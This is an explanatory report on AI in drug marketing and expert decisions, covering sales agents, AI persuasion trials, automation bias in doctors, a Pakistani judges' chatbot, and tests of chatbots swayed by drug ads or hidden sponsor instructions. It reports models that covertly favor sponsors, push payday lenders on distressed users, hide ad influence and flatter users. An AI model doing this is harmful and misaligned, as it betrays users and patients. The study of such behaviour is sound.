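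IQVIA's agent is also meant for staff who deal with whole institutions. Pahare, who manages the product, writes that it helps these staff identify key people in a health system and coordinate how they approach them, using data that include formularies, the lists of drugs that an insurer or hospital covers. The people who decide what goes on a formulary are closer to purchasing officials than to prescribing doctors, and one of their decisions can affect thousands of patients.

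The number of companies using these agents is harder to establish. Veeva's *150+ Customers Live on Vault CRM* refers to the underlying sales software, in which representatives plan and record their visits. Far fewer customers used the AI agents, whose status Veeva gave as "Early Customers 1–10" before a conference in May 2026. Veeva quotes a Novo Nordisk manager as saying that his company is "going to be using" two of them. Salesforce names Pfizer, Novartis, AstraZeneca, Takeda and AbbVie among the early adopters of its own AI product for drug companies, but does not specify which functions each uses. Large companies are evidently buying this software, but these statements do not show how often an AI agent decides which doctor gets a visit.

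Researchers are already proposing more detailed models. *Personalization as a Game* (2026) treats the doctor as a strategic player who weighs clinical evidence, colleagues' choices, insurers' paperwork, her tolerance for risk and her habits. It cites IQVIA for the claim that sorting doctors into broad groups explains less than 15% of the variation in how their prescribing changes. IQVIA profits from selling finer targeting, and some of the remaining variation is probably chance that no model could predict.

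All the agents described so far help a human, who may ignore their advice. An AI brand representative is a chatbot that answers doctors' questions about a company's own drug, for example inside their patient-record software. It could reach a doctor just as she is choosing a treatment. Her questions would reveal her doubts about the drug, whereas Ahari had to learn of such doubts by talking to doctors or their staff. Veeva, IQVIA and Salesforce present their agents as assistants to human staff, so their customer lists are not evidence that drug companies have deployed such chatbots.

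### Poor data and slow approval

Vendors admit that much of the existing software works badly. In *Embracing Intelligence to Meet New Field Engagement Challenges* (2026), Pahare writes that prescribing data, records of past contacts and insurance information often sit in separate systems, and that recommendations arrive late or seem disconnected from the real situation. She is selling a remedy, so she has a reason to stress the problem, but the consulting firm Deloitte agrees. Its *Can AI help biopharma sales reps become more effective* adds that representatives can be skeptical of AI and may not adopt a tool whose suggestions seem generic or badly timed.

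Another obstacle is that drug companies' medical, legal and regulatory staff review promotional material before anyone uses it, so an AI system usually has to choose among approved texts. If a company wanted 20 messages, each in versions for 50 types of doctor, and each version took five hours to review, it would need 5,000 hours of review. PMLiVE's *How pharma companies can use AI to scale personalized engagement* says that companies need a new approach to producing material, as well as good data and mature systems.

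AI may weaken this limit. Veeva quotes a Moderna manager as saying that Moderna's early use of an AI checking tool brings it closer to a review process with parts that are "nearly touch-free". Faster review could let companies correct outdated claims sooner, but it would also make writing a different message for every doctor easier. Checking each message for accuracy would not stop companies from using true findings selectively.

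### Do these systems change prescribing?

IQVIA claims that these tools increase prescriptions. Pahare reports a "prescription uplift" of more than 20% within six months of companies applying AI to targeting and coordination. She does not name the drugs, give the number of doctors or describe a comparison group. The new drug that Montoya and colleagues studied rose from almost none to about 10% of prescriptions for its type in two years, so prescriptions for a new drug can easily grow by 20% in six months without any new software.

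IQVIA's other figures measure what representatives did, not how doctors responded. Pahare reports that in early use the agent cut the time representatives spent on preparation and follow-up by 27% and increased a combined measure of contacts across channels by 17%. The time savings would lower the cost of each contact, but extra contacts matter little if doctors don't respond. Pahare also cites "controlled pilot studies" in which coverage of companies' target lists increased by 12–26%.

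No independent trial appears to have tested whether these systems change prescribing. The closest evidence is Liu (2024), which analyzed a large randomized experiment at a leading insurance agency in China. The agency gave some agents an AI estimate of how much each consumer wanted insurance. The AI based its estimates on consumers' activity on social media advertisements, which all the agents could already see. Agents who received the estimates concentrated on the keenest consumers and sold 14% more.

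The insurance agents gained from better analysis of data they already had, and Veeva and IQVIA promise drug representatives the same kind of analysis. Scoring doctors could plausibly help representatives in the same way. But the insurance agents were looking for people who already wanted to buy, whereas a drug company gains most from visiting doctors who would not otherwise prescribe the drug, and those doctors may be much harder to identify.

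## Experiments on AI persuasion and on professionals who receive AI advice

In text conversations, AI can now change ordinary people's opinions more than champion debaters can. Whether it could do the same to a doctor or a judge is much less certain, because most experiments with professionals measured how often they followed AI advice that was sometimes mistaken. Nobody stood to gain from those mistakes, whereas a sponsor's AI would tilt its advice toward the decision the sponsor wants. Most of these professionals also received a single fixed answer, while an AI engaged in live persuasion replies to objections and keeps arguing.

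### AI against champion debaters

The best evidence on how AI persuades the public comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

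The human persuaders had strong incentives, and some groups had a lot of help. All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues, earned £30 an hour for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinions (points) | How much further the AI moved them (points) |
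|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI moved people by almost 13 points, about one and a half times as far as the debaters did. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effectiveness in the first two experiments, and none scored higher than the AI.

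A fourth experiment measured behavior. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children competed with the AI to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the chat.

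There are several reasons to expect a smaller effect on professionals. The participants were paid for their time, while a busy doctor can close the window after one message. The human persuaders were also strangers to them, so the AI did not have to compete with a sales representative the listener had known for years. Knowledge may also reduce the effect, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. A cardiologist knows far more about heart drugs than most people know about any policy, but extending the trend that far would be a guess.

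An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. It combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, although results varied widely between studies. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. The newer models and longer exchanges in the debating experiments probably explain most of the difference in results.

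Policy opinions have no agreed right answer, so those experiments could not show whether people ended up wrong. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions with two possible answers. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. Quiz takers chose the right answer 89% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it and 85% when a human did. They chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35% when a human did. Some would have chosen those answers anyway, so the differences between Claude and the humans are more informative than the percentages themselves.

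Claude's influence weakened over the course of the quiz, but the human persuaders' influence did not. The quiz takers also had their own money at stake, which gatekeepers usually do not, and this may have made them harder to mislead.

### Many claims or a tailored message

The AI's main advantage over the debaters seems to have been speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes two attempts to remove this advantage.

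The researchers first coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. In comparisons within the same experiment, the AI led by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 points after it, but the debaters' improvement was small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers then made the AI write at the debaters' speed and keep its messages about as short as theirs, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

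Slowing the AI also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made, from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were barely more likely to think that their partner had lied when more of the partner's claims were false. The slower AI differed in speed, length and number of claims, so the experiment does not prove that the number of claims caused the difference in persuasiveness.

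Professionals are better equipped than the public to spot a false claim in their own field, but 37 claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, which leaves no time to look anything up. A doctor who wanted to check the claims would have to do it later or insist on a shorter argument.

There is little direct evidence on whether personalization persuades better than a large number of facts. Only one of the 12 comparisons that Hölbling and colleagues reviewed used personalization. In the debating experiments, human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, careful listening or their partner's values were no more persuasive than those who said they relied on facts. That counts somewhat against tailoring, but these persuaders were humans typing slowly to strangers, and they had no records of the strangers' past decisions.

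The two approaches may also overlap. Each additional claim might persuade a little, or a long list might simply make a case look strong. A persuader who makes many claims might also be more likely to hit on the one that convinces a particular listener. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart. If the last one is right, a sponsor with good data on a doctor could leave out the other 36 claims, and a short tailored message might work as well as a long general one.

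### When doctors and an AI disagree

AI advice can make doctors more accurate. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians from 21 countries on multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Each physician answered a question alone, then saw an AI's answer with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. After judging whether each passage supported that answer, the physician could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones.

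False reliance occurs when a professional who was right unaided accepts wrong advice from an AI system. How often it happened depended heavily on whether the cited passages seemed to support the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and the physician was right, she kept her own answer 35% of the time if a passage seemed to support the AI, and 92% of the time if none did. When the AI was right and the physician was wrong, she adopted its answer 77% of the time if at least one passage seemed to support it, and 34% of the time if none did.

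An example of 100 disagreements, with the AI right in 80 and the doctor right in 20, shows what these rates imply. That split is close to the one in the study, where the AI was right in 171 of the 219 disagreements in which one of them had the correct answer.

| | Doctor's errors corrected (of 80) | Doctor's right answers kept (of 20) | Right answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor ignores the AI | 0 | 20 | 20 |
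| Citations never seem to support the AI | 27.2 | 18.4 | 45.6 |
| Mix of citations found in the study | 51.2 | 13.0 | 64.2 |
| Citations always seem to support the AI | 61.6 | 7.0 | 68.6 |
| Doctor always follows the AI | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Apparent support raises the total from 45.6 to 68.6 right answers, so doctors and their patients gain overall. But the number of right answers that doctors abandon also rises, from 1.6 to 13, and those 13 patients would have been better off if their doctor had never consulted the AI.

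The overall gain depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right in a share *r* of disagreements, doctors give the correct answer in 0.77*r* + 0.35(1 − *r*) of cases with apparent support and in 0.34*r* + 0.92(1 − *r*) without it. Apparent support therefore improves accuracy only when *r* is above 0.57. Suppose a sponsor's influence made the AI right in only 40 of 100 disagreements, while every answer still came with a convincing source. Doctors would get about 52 right, compared with 60 if they ignored the AI.

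These figures are rough because the AI was wrong and the physician right in only 48 cases, 23 with apparent support and 25 without. The 35% could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also did not vary the citations at random. Physicians judged them after seeing the AI's answer, and a physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously. Some of the overall improvement may have come from thinking about each question twice.

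Still, no passage could truly have supported a wrong answer, so physicians sometimes mistook a passage on the right topic for proof. The source links in OpenEvidence's answers could have the same effect. They let a doctor check an answer, but they may also make her feel she doesn't need to.

### How far experience protects

Wrong advice can mislead even experienced radiologists, though they resist it better than beginners do. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

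| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because the radiologists always had a suggestion, so each gap also includes the help from right ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that real systems err far less often than 12 times in 40 and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

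Experience protected readers better in a smaller experiment on brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers who looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both with and without the AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. The type of advice may also matter, since an expert can look at a marked spot and dismiss it, but a suggested rating for a whole mammogram is harder to check.

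An AI can also mislead by leaving something out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined images with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. A sponsor's assistant might have a similar effect if it listed several brands and omitted a cheap generic, although choosing a drug is very different from searching an image.

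The format of the advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, either unaided or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. A bare diagnosis and a list of five possible diagnoses had smaller effects that could be due to chance.

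The list was also the most misleading format. When its top diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for either of the other formats. This is surprising, because seeing a list of alternatives might be expected to make radiologists think more broadly. But the comparison rests on few cases. GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20, depending on the format, and the wrong cases were not always the same ones. The step-by-step version was also right more often than the others, which explains part of its advantage.

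Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested a model with a consistent bias, whereas the wrong answers in the experiments above did not consistently favor one diagnosis or treatment. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants cases of respiratory failure, with an AI's ratings of three possible causes. One of the researchers said such a bias could arise by accident if doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, because a model trained on their records may learn to treat being female as a sign of lower risk.

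Clinicians were about 73% accurate without AI. HealthDay (2023) reports that an ordinary AI model raised their accuracy and a systematically biased one lowered it. According to the University of Michigan, showing clinicians an explanation of the AI's reasoning did not reliably protect them from the biased model's errors, because they had to understand the explanation before they could spot the flaw.

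A biased model's errors consistently point the same way, as those of a sponsor's assistant do. But nobody wants the biased model's errors, so an honest developer who finds them will try to fix them. A sponsor's tilt may also be harder to notice, because a doctor who chooses the more expensive of two acceptable drugs hasn't made a mistake that a colleague would catch.

Professionals sometimes have the opposite problem and ignore good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This reluctance might weaken a sponsor's influence, but it would also deprive patients of the benefit of honest advice. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, by contrast, AI support for breast screening raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and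 cut the reading workload by 44%.

### Finding out that an adviser is wrong

People can learn to distrust a bad AI adviser, but usually only if someone tells them when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI that argued for a set answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently wrong AI persuaded them 21% of the time and a consistently right one 67%. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong AI persuaded participants 48% of the time.

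The participants were not professionals working in their own field, and a doctor can often recognize bad advice before seeing the outcome. When she can't, she has to learn from the outcome, and the quality of that feedback varies. A radiologist may see the biopsy result a week later, but a doctor who chose one of two similar drugs will rarely find out whether the other would have worked better. An official who bought mediocre software may have changed jobs by the time anyone notices the problem.

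Feedback may also fail to expose a sponsor's assistant that is accurate about everything except the sponsor's product. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, some people had four conversations with an accurate AI just before it argued for a false answer. It persuaded them more often than chance would explain. Only 24 people were in this group, but the result suggests that a good record can make a single piece of bad advice more dangerous.

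### An AI assistant for Pakistani judges

The evidence on judges comes from real courts. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One group of 1,197 received the chatbot and a course on how to use it, a second group of 180 received the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and a third group of 182 received only the general course.

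The specific course greatly increased judges' use of the chatbot. Those who took it sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for those who had the chatbot and the general course.

Court records count cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers compared districts with different shares of judges who had received the chatbot and the specific course early. They estimate that a district resolved 6.3% more cases, or an extra 1,848 a year, when a fifth of its judges had received both early.

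That estimate may be too high. If only the judges with the chatbot worked faster, each must have resolved about 31% more cases (0.063/0.20). The average judge in the trial decided 115 cases a month, so that would be about 36 extra cases a month from roughly 22 prompts. Colleagues may also have benefited, although the researchers looked for such an effect and found none. A district's share of treated judges also depended on how many had volunteered for the program, which was not random.

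The trial gives only partial evidence on whether the rulings themselves changed:

- **Appeals.** The rate of appeals to other judges within the trial courts fell by less than 1%, so the extra cases apparently did not provoke more challenges.
- **Reversals.** Higher courts take years to review cases, so it is too early to know whether they will overturn more of these rulings.
- **Writing.** Opinions by judges with the chatbot contained more text that a detection tool classified as AI-written. A language model's comparison of each judge's opinions from before and after the course suggested a slight improvement in quality, if any change at all.
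- **Bias.** Mehmood and colleagues detected no change in how judges wrote about women or religion.

None of these measures shows whether some kinds of litigant began to win more often. Rulings could come to favor landlords or banks, for example, without changing the appeal rate if the losing tenants and borrowers could not afford to appeal.

The chat records show how much room there would be for such a tilt. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a law or procedure. In about a fifth, they delegated substantial parts of their work, asking the chatbot to assess which decision was right, supply the reasoning or draft an order with little input of their own. The specific course appears to have shifted use toward safer tasks such as improving and summarizing text.

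JudgeGPT also had standing instructions that judges could not see or change. In this trial, it was instructed to be a helpful legal assistant and to cite only the cases it had been given. A company that supplied such a tool could add a sentence favoring its own position, and a judge would have no direct way to know.

### No trial yet of a sponsor's AI on professionals

No published trial appears to have tested whether an AI pursuing a sponsor's goal can persuade practicing professionals. JudgeGPT conversed with real judges but was not given a side to argue. In the experiments with doctors and radiologists, the AI systems gave advice but did not defend it. The experiments in which AI systems argued for a set position were done with members of the public.

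The experiments with doctors could understate what a sponsor's AI might achieve. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI was substantially more persuasive than a hint that only stated the same answer. A doctor can ignore a printed suggestion she doubts, but an AI in conversation could ask about her doubt and answer it. A sponsor could also choose which doctors to approach, while the experiments included everyone who agreed to take part.

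They could also overstate it, because the physicians in these studies had good reason to think the AI was trying to help, and many would be more guarded with a chatbot that carried a drug company's name. Doctors lose that protection if the sponsor is hidden, for instance when advertising changes the answer of an assistant they consider neutral. Knowing that advice comes from a machine may not protect them enough. In one experiment Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. In another, physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately after seeing wrong AI suggestions.

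A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give physicians invented cases in which two drugs are equally suitable, and randomly assign them either a neutral assistant or one secretly instructed to favor a particular drug. If the neutral group chose that drug half the time, a standard calculation suggests that about 390 decisions per group would be enough to detect a rise to 60%. Chanda and colleagues collected 736 decisions from 46 physicians, so a trial only somewhat larger than theirs might be enough. Researchers would need some extra physicians because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. They would also have to tell everyone about the deception afterward.

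## Tests of the AI assistants that professionals consult

A sponsor can influence a professional without contacting her, by influencing the AI assistant she consults. Suppose an advertisement makes an assistant recommend a company's drug for 13 more patients out of every 100, and doctors follow the assistant's recommendation half the time. Six or seven more of those 100 patients then get the drug. Researchers have measured sponsors' influence on assistants in several ways. Evidence on whether professionals follow assistants comes from the previous section, where physicians accepted wrong answers that had convincing citations.

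Assistants are also much easier to experiment on than people. A supplier could test a new message on an assistant in an afternoon, while testing it on purchasing officials would take decades. The supplier could then use the most effective wording to reach every official who consults that assistant.

A sponsored answer may also be harder to recognize than an ordinary advertisement. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) points out that the model answering a question also chooses which products to highlight and how to describe them.

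### Drug ads before a clinical question

The most direct test in medicine is *Ad-verse Effects*, which Mahmud Omar of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and colleagues published in The Lancet Digital Health on November 11, 2026. They gave 33 clinical cases written by physicians to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and analyzed 258,559 responses. In the main experiment, according to Jeannot's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (2026), the model had to choose one of four drugs for a patient. It received either the case alone or the case with a drug ad just before it. The ad was clearly labeled as paid, and it described the product but contained no request to recommend it.

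Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that the models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the ad and 47.6% with it. In four combinations of a model and a case, the share rose from 0% without the ad to 100% with it. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a drug for heart failure. Such complete reversals were rare, since 12 models and 33 cases allow up to 396 combinations.

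The effect depended heavily on who made the model:

| Models | Increase in choices of the advertised drug |
|---|---|
| Google's three Gemini models | More than 20 percentage points each |
| OpenAI's models | 3 to 18 points |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | No clear effect |

A company can evidently build a model that largely resists this kind of ad. The results do not show whether Anthropic trained its models to do so or the resistance was a by-product of other training. Omar and colleagues tested the versions available in February 2026. All three companies have since released newer models, whose figures could be higher or lower.

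The models mentioned the ad in only 29.9% of a subset of free-text answers, with rates ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Jeannot adds that answers choosing the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's claims, compared with 19.4% for other answers. Some of that difference is expected, because recommendations and ads both list a drug's benefits. The models' stated confidence did not change, so it would not have warned a doctor that anything was wrong.

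Ads did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs, which suggests that they influenced the models' choices among reasonable options but did not make the models recommend whatever was advertised.

The test differs from real use in that the researchers put a single ad directly into the question and asked only one question per conversation. If a company shows an ad to the user but never passes its text to the model, this effect should not occur. But a model that reads ads throughout a long conversation might shift more than these models did. Omar and colleagues recommend testing assistants with and without promotional material, and keeping that material separate from clinical advice.

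They also did not test specialist medical assistants such as OpenEvidence, which carries drug advertising. A specialist tool does not necessarily have better judgment. Dennstädt's *Medicine: Leading LLMs clearly outperform specialized small language models* describes a study in which general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic outperformed both OpenEvidence and a competitor, UpToDate Expert AI.

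### What a shift among acceptable drugs can cost

An answer can be medically sound even if an ad determined it. At the average rates in *Ad-verse Effects*, about 48 of every 100 answers recommend the advertised drug when the ad is present. About 35 of those would have recommended it without the ad, and the other 13 or so recommend it because of the ad. A doctor who reads one of the 48 cannot tell which kind it is, and a reviewer who checks all 48 against clinical guidelines may find nothing wrong.

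The shift still matters if the drugs differ in price. Suppose doctors ask an assistant about 1,000 patients, and the advertised drug costs $3,000 a year more than an equally good alternative. The ad changes 126 recommendations. If doctors follow half of them, 63 patients get the more expensive drug, and patients and insurers pay an extra $189,000 a year for no added medical benefit. An ad for the cheaper drug would save money, but companies have less reason to advertise cheap generics.

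A simulation without ads suggests how large such costs could become. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study by Sato and colleagues that used more than 177,000 fictional patients. The researchers told five models the patient's disease and the active ingredient, and asked which product to use. The models were Google's MedGemma and Gemini 3.1 Flash, Meta's Llama 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. On average, 5.5 approved products contained the ingredient, but a single product received 97.5% of first choices.

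The favored products were mostly brand-name drugs that were prominent in Google searches or had their own Wikipedia pages. If real prescriptions had followed the models' choices, the annual cost of the drugs would have risen by $55.6 million, roughly eleven times the original total. The real increase might be smaller, because American pharmacists can often supply a generic when a doctor prescribes a brand. Asking the models to prefer cheaper products helped only somewhat.

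Past marketing may therefore already influence AI assistants, since it helped make these brands prominent in the assistants' training text. The study found a link with prominence but did not test what caused it. Sponsors can also publish new material for assistants to find. Researchers at Simon Fraser University asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, and the chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers (*New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice*, 2026).

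### When the assistant has instructions to favor a sponsor

The company that runs an assistant has more control over it than an advertiser does, because the company writes the assistant's hidden standing instructions, like those of JudgeGPT. Earlier in 2026, Wu and colleagues found that most of the 23 models they tested would recommend a sponsor's more expensive flight if the models' instructions encouraged it.

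*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this work with 12 models. Ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two were OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Each model played a travel-booking assistant whose instructions named three sponsoring airlines. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai and had two options with similar schedules, a sponsored flight that cost $1,200–1,500 and an unsponsored one that cost $500–700.

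The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. Maier and colleagues then tested four versions of a short instruction added to the user's message.

| What the user added | Sponsored flight recommended by open-weight models | By the two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
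| Disregard any instruction to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last instruction, which asked for a table and told the model to choose by price, nearly eliminated the effect. The price rule worked almost as well without the table, so a user who asks only for a neutral comparison may get less protection.

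A doctor choosing among equally good drugs could give a similar instruction, asking for the cheapest suitable one. But Maier and colleagues tested the instruction only on flights, and medical choices are often harder to reduce to a rule. If one drug is cheaper but has worse side effects, the doctor has to weigh the two, and the assistant writes the description of the side effects in the table. She also has to know that she needs the instruction. The user's instruction worked better than one given on the company's side. When Maier and colleagues added a standing company instruction to put customers first, GPT-4o still recommended the sponsored flight in 26% of trials, down from 45%.

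GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations also depended on the user's wealth. It recommended the sponsored flight to 10–15% of users with $500 and 88–93% of users with $200,000, while the size of the website's commission made little difference. If newer assistants behave similarly, they might recommend more expensive options to professionals who spend someone else's money, such as officials with large budgets, but nobody seems to have tested this.

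The exact percentages are uncertain because Maier and colleagues used another AI model to classify the replies. The same replies from the open-weight models were classified as recommending the sponsored flight in 47%, 65% or 71% of trials, depending on which model classified them. The table instruction reduced the share to below 2% with all three classifying models.

The most worrying result involved a harmful product, the expensive short-term loans that payday lenders offer. The assistants were told to promote three sponsors, all payday lenders, and the user described being in financial distress. The open-weight models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. A keyword search identified these replies and could have counted some warnings against the lenders as promotion, but a manual check of 30 replies suggested that this happened less than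 2% of the time.

Maier and colleagues did not try the table instruction in this case. They argue that someone in financial distress cannot shop around, so only safer model training would help.

This seems to conflict with *Ad-verse Effects*, where ads did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable products. One likely reason is that the drug ads only described a product, whereas the lenders' assistant was instructed to promote one. The models also differed, since Maier and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini models. The newest model they tested, an open-weight Qwen model from April 2026, promoted the lenders in 97 of 100 trials, so the problem is not limited to old models. Professionals are probably better at rejecting an obviously harmful suggestion than a person who urgently needs money.

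Outsiders can also hide instructions for an assistant in a document that a professional asks it to read. This is a recognized security risk called prompt injection.

### AI judges and stronger advocates

In court, a sponsor can influence an assistant openly by submitting a better argument. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how much this helps when the judge is an AI. Persuadability here means how often a change in advocacy, with the facts unchanged, changes the conclusion of a human or AI decision-maker. A judge should be somewhat persuadable, since hearing arguments is pointless if they cannot change the result, but a judge who is too persuadable will favor whichever side has the better lawyer.

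The two researchers, who work at Irish universities, chose 15 cases in which real appeals judges had disagreed, so that neither answer was clearly wrong. Five came from the United States, five from England and Wales, and five from Ireland. The experiment then had three steps:

1. Four AI advocates (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote 1,200 arguments, with equal numbers for each side of each case.
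2. For each trial, the researchers randomly drew a case and one argument for each side, always from two different advocates.
3. They gave the facts and both arguments to 20 AI judges and asked who should win. Some of these judges were the same model with more or less time to reason.

If the quality of the argument made no difference, each advocate would win half the time, because it appeared at random on either side. Suttle and Lillis therefore measure persuadability as the distance from 50%:

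|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins and *n* is the number of trials between them. An advocate that wins 75 of 100 trials gives a value of 50/200, or 0.25. For the parties, this is a large effect. It means that moving the better advocate from one side to the other changes a party's chance of winning by twice that amount, or 50 percentage points, on average.

Every AI judge was persuadable to some extent. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58% to about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate (usually GPT-5.1) beat the weakest (usually GPT-4o) in 63% to just over 90% of trials. Swapping these two advocates between sides therefore changed a party's average chance of winning by 26 to 81 percentage points.

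A low score is not always a good sign, as the results for five of the judges show.

| AI judge | Strongest advocate beat the weakest | Result changed when the arguments came in the opposite order | Judge changed its mind after hearing only the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
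| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5-nano changed its decision in 58% of trials when the arguments came in the opposite order, although it looks the hardest to persuade in the first column. It evidently could not tell strong arguments from weak ones. The large commercial models were more stable, but reversing the order, which has nothing to do with law, still changed 11% to 18% of their decisions.

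For the last column, Suttle and Lillis first asked each model to decide from the facts alone, then gave it an argument for the other side with no rebuttal. The large commercial models rarely changed their conclusion, but most of the others usually did. A human judge might create a similar situation by pasting one party's brief into a chatbot.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision 55% of the time when the conversation included its earlier decision, compared with 11% when it didn't. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can result from training models to be helpful. If a judge argues with a chatbot about its answer, the chatbot could therefore repeat her own opinion, or that of one side in the case.

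It is less clear why the stronger arguments were persuasive. Legal content was part of the reason. An advocate that had seen the arguments from the real case beat the same model without them more often than it lost in all eight comparisons, although its win rate ranged only from 51% to 68%. Two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments also preferred GPT-5.1's overall. But the AI judges consistently ranked GPT-4o last and neither graduate did, so the AI judges were probably also responding to something the graduates did not value. The graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, which shows how subjective the task is.

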